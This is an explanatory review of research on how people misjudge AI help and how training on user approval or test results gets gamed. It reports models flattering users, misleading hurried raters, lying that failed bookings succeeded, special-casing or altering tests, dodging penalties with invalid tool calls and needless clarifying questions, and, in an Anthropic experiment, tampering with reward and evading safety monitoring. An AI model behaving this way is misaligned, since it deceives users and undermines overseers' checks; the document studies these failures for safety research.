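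## Why people misjudge the help they get

Felt helpfulness can be too high, too low or about right, so optimism about AI can't fully explain why people misjudge the help they get. The table compares the main cases, and its last column classifies each disagreement between felt helpfulness and measured performance as a wrong estimate, a preference that performance does not support, or ratings that don't distinguish successes from failures.

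| Setting | What people felt | Measured result | Felt help was | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday tasks with a chatbot | Forecast saving of 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds saved | Too high | Wrong estimate |
| Experienced programmers, early 2025 | 20% less time | 19% more time | Too high | Wrong estimate |
| Writing a web server with Copilot | About 35% faster | About 56% faster | Too low | Wrong estimate |
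| Students writing secure code | Answers more secure with AI | Less secure on four of five tasks | Too high | Wrong estimate |
| Overcooked, cooperation optional | Partner mildly cooperative | At least 70% of offers ignored | Slightly too high | Wrong estimate |
| Hanabi, SmartBot and Other-Play | Clear preference for SmartBot | Similar scores | Higher for one of two equals | Preference |
| Judging fat in meals | Most preferred ingredient lists | More AI errors missed with lists | Higher for the riskier aid | Preference |
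| Diagnosing sore throats | More trust in a checklist than in AI | Better predictions with AI | Too low | Preference |
| Eardrum photographs, wrong advice | Confidence unchanged | Accuracy down from 41% to 25% | Too high | Ratings miss failures |
| AI scribes in San Francisco | 86.5% reported saving time | Average time fell, but answers barely matched individual logs | Right only on average | Ratings miss failures |
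| Customer service agents | 40 conversations rated satisfying | 57.5% failed, as did 57.3% overall | Unrelated | Ratings miss failures |
| Hanabi, Off-Belief agents | Among the best ratings | Higher scores than with two other learned agents | About right | None |
| Law school questions with AI explanations | Highest ratings | Highest accuracy | About right | None |

Surprising gaps between felt and measured help attract more attention than agreement does, so the table can't show how common gaps are. These gaps have five likely causes. People can't see how they would have done without the AI. They may mistake fluent output for correct output, or easier work for faster work. They often give their opinion before all the drawbacks have appeared, and their existing beliefs about AI affect what they notice. An experiment to test one of these causes has to vary that cause and little else.

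### Guessing one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*), tested whether people know how well they do with AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the LSAT and required them to prompt GPT-4o at least once per question. Afterwards, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have got right without AI. For the measured baseline, the researchers used an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions unaided.

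A second study had 452 participants, of whom 245 used the AI and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised participants extra money for accurately estimating their own scores.

| Questions right, out of 20 | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, estimated | 16.5 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Study 1, measured | 13.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, estimated | 17.1 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, measured | 13.3 | 9.7 | 3.6 |

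In the second study, people overestimated their scores by almost four points with or without AI, so the AI didn't cause the error. The promise of money didn't remove it. Both groups were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People with AI rated their confidence at 86 on a 100-point scale when they were right and 83 when they were wrong.

People can overestimate their scores without overestimating the AI's help, because help is the difference between two scores. In the second study, both groups overestimated their own scores by about the same amount, so the difference between their estimates was 3.5 points, almost exactly the measured gain.

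In the first study, the same people estimated both the score they had just earned with the AI and the score they would have earned alone. They overstated the first by 3.5 points and the second by only 2.2, so they credited the AI with a gain of 4.9 points when the measured gain was 3.5. People who had actually worked alone estimated their score at 13.6, while people who only imagined working alone estimated theirs at 11.6. This suggests that having to imagine the baseline distorts how helpful the AI feels, though the two estimates come from separate studies and only one of them offered money for accuracy.

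METR's first trial also supports the explanation that people misjudge AI's help because they lack a baseline. The programmers knew how long their tasks had taken with AI but misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A missing baseline can't explain the forecasts for everyday chatbot tasks, which were wrong about how long the tasks would take with AI.

### Fluent reasoning

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a model's reasoning people saw. Their 559 participants answered ten LSAT-style questions with an AI. One group saw only GPT-5's answers, and another also saw a short summary of its reasoning. The rest read the full reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, before they could press a button to reveal its answer. The researchers chose the questions so that each model got five of the ten right.

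| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Score, out of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Estimated score | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The fairest comparison is between answers with and without a summary, because GPT-5 wrote both. The summary made people trust and enjoy the AI more, but they scored no better. Fluent text can therefore raise ratings without improving results. The summary had much less effect on people's estimates of their own scores. The difference between overestimates of 1.7 and 2.0 could be due to chance, and people overestimated a good deal even when they saw only the answer.

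People who read the full reasoning overestimated their performance significantly more than those who saw only answers. This was because they got more questions wrong, not because they gave higher estimates. They also used a different model and had to take an extra step to see its answer, so the amount of text may not explain the difference.

In a further analysis, the overestimates were linked to how pleasant people found the interaction, not to how much they trusted the AI. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake easy reading for understanding. But people who think they did well may also remember the experience as more pleasant.

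### Easier work and faster work

Doctors who used the AI scribe DAX reported a lighter workload but saved no measurable time. This doesn't show that they mistook less effort for less time, since a doctor can feel relieved and still know how long the notes took. To test for that mistake, researchers would have to make a task easier without making it shorter and then ask people how long it had taken, which the trials of scribes and coding assistants did not do.

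In *Explaining Too Much?*, sessions lasted 43 minutes on average for people who saw only answers and 59 minutes for people who also saw summaries, but the two groups' workload ratings did not differ significantly (43.9 and 45.6 out of 100). People can evidently spend an extra quarter of an hour on a task without rating its workload much higher. However, part of the extra time went on additional questions about the reasoning, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate how long the session had taken. People may plausibly mistake ease for speed, but the evidence is indirect.

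### Costs that come later or fall on others

When people rate the help they get, they can't report effects that haven't appeared yet. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial in which students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid took a surprise test 45 days later. They scored 57.5%, while students who had studied without it scored 68.5%. A rating collected on the day of study would not have reflected this loss, even if the student answered honestly. Lobentanzer doesn't report what the students thought of the help, so they may have suspected that they were learning less.

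The delay can also last only hours. In a matched comparison of 99 clinicians, also described by Lobentanzer, users of the DAX scribe spent about 46 seconds less on documentation per patient, but their work in the medical record after hours increased. Anyone who judged the scribe by the clinic day alone would have overestimated how much it helped.

Extra work for other people is even harder to notice, as with the slower code reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Better judgment would not correct this error, because the programmer may never see the reviewer's extra work.

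### Believing in an AI that isn't there

The cleanest way to test the effect of prior belief is to tell people an AI is helping them when none is. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had 369 people solve word puzzles. They told a third that an AI would adjust the difficulty based on their webcam image, and another third that it would do so based on their mistakes. The rest expected no help. Nobody received any, and everyone's puzzles were equally difficult.

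People who believed they had an AI expected to do better and still rated their performance higher afterwards, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of people who expected no help. In a second experiment, 100 people each worked both with and without the imaginary webcam system. Their ratings of their performance again improved, but their error rates did not. The system gave no real help, so belief alone must have made people feel helped.

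In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, flattering descriptions of real models similarly raised participants' opinions of the models but did not improve the participants' work. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) reports no significant effect of positive or negative framing, but the researchers did not check whether participants had taken in the framing, so this is weak evidence against an effect.

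Belief may sometimes change performance too. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people worked faster and better with a fake AI, even after the researchers told them to expect poor results. If belief caused the improvement, a user who credits the fake AI is partly correct, although the software did nothing.

Knowing more about AI does not seem to stop people from misjudging their own performance. In both 2024 studies of LSAT scores, participants who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of .21 and .20).

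### A human expert presented as an AI

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) describes an experiment in which teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, and each saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams consisted of three newcomers. In twelve others, two newcomers flew with "Alice". The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI, but an expert experimenter secretly did the flying and talking.

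Teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings, even though they had an expert at the controls. The gap was significant in the second and third of three sessions, but not in the first. Over the same sessions, people's opinion of Alice improved. At first they rated her less helpful than newcomers rated a human in the same role, but by the third session that difference had disappeared and their trust in her had grown.

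Believing in an AI teammate apparently harmed performance here, whereas descriptions of an AI left people's output unchanged in the experiments by Kosch and Morabito. The task may explain the difference. Someone solving a puzzle or writing a message can ignore what they believe about the AI, but on a shared spacecraft, each pilot's movements depend on what they expect the others to do. Alice's teammates pressed their controls more often than people in all-human teams, although Alice pressed hers about as often as a human in her seat. Her teammates also talked less, but this can't fully explain their worse performance, because the gap remained in rounds where nobody was allowed to speak.

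Alternatively, the label may have had little effect on the result, because the teams differed in other ways. The expert used a desktop screen and a voice-altering device, while everyone else wore a headset. All-human teams had three beginners learning together, whereas Alice had nothing to learn. The researchers also ran the two kinds of team in separate phases. They dropped 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly for technical faults but five because a member missed a session, and only one of the 13 teams with Alice, so the remaining all-human teams may have been unusually committed.

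These differences are large enough that the study can't establish that the belief itself caused the harm. A better test would change only the label. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) does this by labeling some players as AI when all of them are human. However, the players in that study are bargaining as rivals rather than working as teammates.

### Whether experience corrects the error

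If people misjudge AI because they haven't used it enough, their opinions should change with practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

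Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users were probably not just discouraged by hard work. Both also named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Using the models seems to have lowered people's opinion of them, while people who couldn't use them grew more hopeful. That lower opinion isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Hong and colleagues compare group averages over time, which can't show whether the people who gained most from AI were the ones who still valued it.

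Practice helped the programmers in METR's first trial much less, and their estimates barely changed. Alice's teammates saw "Success" or "Failure" after every round, and their opinion of her rose while their teams stayed behind. In both cases, people learned how their work had gone but not how it would have gone otherwise. Laboratory novices also lacked that comparison, but they may have found it easier to trace a failed step to a particular piece of advice.

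Prompting people to reflect is not a reliable remedy. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average, people who had used an AI guessed 0.5 points too low, those who had also received feedback on their own thinking guessed 0.6 too low, and those who had not used AI guessed 0.9 too low. None of the differences between these groups was significant. Each group underestimated its scores on average, so people don't always overrate themselves after using AI.

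### When to expect a gap

Prior belief is the best-established cause, since people credited an AI with helping them even when there was no AI. Felt and measured help are also likely to differ when users can't see the baseline or the result, such as a security flaw or an order left unchanged in a database. This pattern appears in several settings, but no experiment described here showed the baseline to only some users and compared their judgments with those of the others. Early ratings always miss problems that appear later, though how much they miss depends on the work. There is strong evidence that fluent output distorts people's trust, but only weak evidence that it distorts their estimates of their own results.

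It is easier to predict that people will misjudge an AI's help than to predict whether they will overrate or underrate it. If people expect a moderate benefit from every AI, as the two programming trials tentatively suggest, they will overrate the tools that help least and underrate those that help most.

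## Training on user approval and how it is gamed

When people misjudge how much an AI helped, the mistake at first affects only their own opinion of it. If a developer then trains a model on their ratings, the mistake also affects how the model responds to everyone else.

### From ratings to a model's behaviour

In RLHF, the reward model stands in for human raters, who could never rate every answer a model produces during training. It learns a score *r* for each answer that fits the choices people made between pairs of answers:

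P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the same score to two answers that people like equally. If people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

When developers train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to raise these scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse where this leads if the training works perfectly:

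new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. The original model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers score alike, and so do all corrections, training has this effect:

| Training pressure (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
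|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the mistake | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

A mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The same process can also reduce agreement. If raters had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the model would agree less than 1% of the time at a β of 10.

Errors can enter before training starts, because raters may be mistaken or have no settled opinion. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from sound ratings. If most users in the data are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with those users, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement even when a user is wrong.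 Training also pushes the language model towards answers unlike those that people rated, and the reward model's scores for these are less reliable.

None of this requires the language model to have a plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a user asks a model to check a household budget that contains a mistake. The model could win approval without helping in at least six ways:

- agreement: approving the budget because the user seems happy with it
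- confident tone: giving a doubtful estimate without mentioning the doubt
- polish: adding tidy tables and references that nobody will check
- hidden errors: avoiding the mistakes a user would spot while making others
- managed expectations: talking the user out of the harder half of the job
- choice of whom to please: flattering only the users who reward flattery

### Agreement

Researchers first looked for the cause of sycophancy in the ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which ones people preferred in a set of Anthropic's training data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers.

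A larger analysis by Meta found a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three human preference datasets.

| How the preferred answer compared with the other | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
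| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60% in the example above. But the preference was often strongest when the user was right, so that agreeing was simply correct. When users made unsound moral or personal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but slightly less often in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

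Shapira and colleagues tested the next step, from ratings to reward models, using factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the formula predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such answers, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes too. They have not yet tested the penalty in training.

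Users seem to like being agreed with. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

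The problem also has sources other than human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader instead of human raters. When the grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. In a separate test of 14 models, without any further training, wrongful agreement rose by seven points when a profile of the user came just before the question.

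### Errors that raters miss

Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters have little time to check. They compared small language models before and after training on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

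For the question task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they imitated a hurried human reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced the work.

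| | Questions, reward from similar judgments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong work approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the version trained on Arena votes. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first column, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

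Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers look for first. They were also harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some of the programs passed every test a student wrote.

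The researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less. This supports the view that flaws in the reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

Most people need well over the three-minute limit to read several thousand words, so the experiment shows what happens when raters can't check the work properly. People with more time would probably catch more errors. However, Wen and colleagues point out that the public votes companies use to train and advertise models often come from people who spend about a minute on each. Weak tests also partly explain the programming result, since no human approval went into that reward.

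The models in this experiment are now very old, and later studies have tested parts of the idea on others. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, more indifferent to the truth of what they said. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined references, which make an answer look polished but which readers seldom check. Using 900 questions about law, science and medicine, Naboulsi compared open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them.

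Asking for citations also sharply increased the number of invented ones, but only in models that had been through those stages. A simple reward model that scored only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This shows how such a reward could encourage fabrication, but not that it did, because a model that has learned to follow instructions is also more likely to supply references when asked. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

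### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In the first of its two accounts, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

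The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

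The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. A model trained to win thumbs-up clicks should do well in such a trial even if it has not become more helpful. In the process described, only the expert testers judged the model independently and noticed something wrong.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert spot checks, let volunteers try some versions early, and offer users a choice of personalities. It planned to base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. This is still a form of approval, but it gives users more time to notice a problem.

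The case clearly shows that a sycophantic model can please users in a trial. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report training the same model without the new reward.

### A model trained to win hearts

Meta has published a more direct test of training on users' clicks. Users of its chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to the heart reward.

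In a live trial, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. If users normally give ten hearts per 10,000 messages, a 28% increase is about three more. Training on such a rare signal lets a few enthusiastic users shape the model for everyone.

The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often used the heart to close a friendly conversation, so a farewell attracted hearts even when it added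 nothing to the answer.

### Users who are easy to please

A tone that pleases most people is easy to notice because everybody sees it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to treat some users differently. They had another language model play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained Llama-3-8B on the results, and repeated this several times.

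In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, but the booking system always failed and they couldn't see the error. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure. To avoid this, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use. Most gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice.

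Training on user approval favours a model that gives encouragement only to the users who want it. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of gets all 100. The approval rate rises only from 98% to 100%, so a developer watching it would have little reason to suspect anything was wrong.

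Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting either. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second AI remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to detect.

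The users were simulated, and the two groups were easy to tell apart because some users were explicitly described as gullible. The researchers report that targeting also emerged without that description. It is uncertain whether real users reveal as much about themselves, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations has plenty of information about them. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them.

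### Conversations that users liked and sometimes regretted

Real conversations can show whether people approve of answers that undermine their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it make their personal decisions.

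Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Typically, users asked for confirmation or instructions and the model supplied them. For example, some users had it confirm that they were under surveillance, and others had it write their messages to a romantic partner word for word.

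The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't really theirs. These users often expressed regret, such as by saying "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had written. The difference makes sense, because people can regret a message once they see its effect, but someone who still holds a false belief doesn't know that anything went wrong. Ratings given in hindsight could therefore catch actions that users regret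 but would often miss false beliefs.

Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Users may also have been in a better mood when a conversation went as they wanted, regardless of what the AI contributed. The higher ratings therefore don't prove that people prefer to have their judgment undermined.

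They also don't show that a model trained by Anthropic would learn to do it. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out such answers. They then picked the best answers using one of Anthropic's preference models, which was trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not change much how common undermining answers were, so the preference model did not favor them as users' clicks did, but it did not filter them out either.

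### The case for approval

Developers have practical reasons to keep training on user approval. Clicks are free, arrive continuously and cover everything people use a chatbot for. They can also reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Supporters also argue that approval respects users' own standards. Han and colleagues object to ordinary RLHF because paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. On this view, a developer who overrides users' reactions replaces their idea of a good answer with its own. Han and colleagues offer some evidence that a heart reflects more than a passing mood, though they do not claim that it measures satisfaction directly. New users with a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts among their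 first-day reactions had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. However, people can keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it, and people also said they would return to the sycophantic models.

The argument is strongest for tasks with no answer to check, such as brainstorming. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, argue that success in open-ended work depends on the user's experience, and they propose using predicted satisfaction as a reward. They collected about 2,100 conversations that users had rated on a five-point scale. One program used only measures of how each conversation unfolded, such as its timing, how often the model repeated itself and how far the topic drifted. Given two conversations, it picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time. A language model given the full text was right 70% of the time, and the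 two combined were right 80% of the time.

The shape of a conversation can matter in itself, because a tutor who keeps repeating the same point is a poor tutor. But if a program can predict satisfaction nearly as well without reading the text, a model trained on that prediction could raise its score by improving only the conversation's rhythm. Gooding and Grefenstette also found that people were especially dissatisfied when a conversation began well and then went badly. As in the experiment with flattering descriptions of models, people judged the AI partly against what they had expected, so a model could also gain approval by promising less. Gooding and Grefenstette tested their reward only on finished conversations, so nobody knows which of these a model trained on it would learn.

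## Training on measured results and how it is gamed

An outcome reward depends on a program's check of the result instead of the user's opinion, so flattery and a confident tone don't raise it. Most of the evidence about this kind of training comes from programming, where checks are easy to run. Models have learned to pass the checks without doing the task, and some of the checks are themselves wrong. Even a correct check doesn't measure any harm the help does the user later.

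### Passing the tests without fixing the fault

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build training tasks from the history of public software projects. They pick a bug that a programmer fixed and restore the code to its state before the fix. The model gets this code and a description of the bug, and edits the files. A program then runs tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. If they all pass, the model receives the reward.

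The model can earn the same reward without fixing the fault by writing code that gives the right answers only for the test inputs. This shortcut is called special-casing, and the Fibonacci function that returned stored values was an example of it.

Training reinforces whichever rewarded solutions the model happened to try. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, the model finds the real fix 5 times and passes by special-casing the tests 15 times. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are shortcuts, so training makes shortcuts more likely. On an easy task, the model usually finds the real fix, so training mostly reinforces that.

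### How often models take shortcuts

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task description, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer was 2. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks set in large software projects, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. In another version of the large-project tasks, where the tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

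On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the instructions told it to pass all the tests, and 1% when they told it to stop and report any faulty test. In the large projects, an option to hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. These rates are for 2025 models on tasks they could not pass honestly, so they don't show how often models take shortcuts in ordinary work.

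Gui found similar behaviour in newer models from six companies. Gui had removed copies of the existing fixes for 20 hard tasks, but nearly every model at some point searched for a copy instead of working out a fix. The searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Pro in which 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes came from finding the answer in the project's history.

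A model that earns its reward by looking up answers learns little about faults that nobody has fixed yet, though a programmer who finds and applies a working fix has often done a good job. Gui believes models learned to look up answers from training tasks where the answers were available. The study tested finished models, so it can't confirm this.

### What else a model learns

Anthropic tested whether a model that learns such shortcuts also learns worse behaviour. The company trained an Opus-sized model on 80 sets of tasks it knew could be gamed, and the model learned to game them. In later simulations, the model also attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

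The model behaved badly when there was a score to win but appeared to behave well in tests without a clear grader, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. The company had deliberately kept flaws it normally works to remove, so the experiment shows what can happen when developers neglect them, not how a typical released model behaves. Anthropic tentatively concludes that gaming during training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents in which AI models attacked computer systems without permission.

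### Training on what users do next

Simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer, so the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of live users as well as on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor converts users' responses to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests and releases the new version.

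Part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, though Jackson and colleagues don't publish the full formula. In a live comparison, training made the model's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain trained an earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the programmer types, on simpler data about which suggestions users accepted or rejected.

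Composer learned two shortcuts that kept its likely failures from counting. One involved tool calls, the requests a model writes in an exact format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

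Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. To see why this pays, suppose that an edit the user keeps earns +1, an edit the user rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the user keeps the edit with probability p, then:

expected reward for editing = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on a hard task, asking a question earns more reward than attempting the task, even if the user's request was clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward to stop the decline.

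Rewards of this kind are partly felt and partly measured. Nobody asks programmers for their opinion, and when they delete code because it crashed, the reward reflects a measured result. When they keep code because it looks right, the reward is closer to a rating, and an annoyed follow-up message is closer still. Users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, so a security flaw that appears a month later can't affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer as tasks get longer, because users will be judging a complete result.

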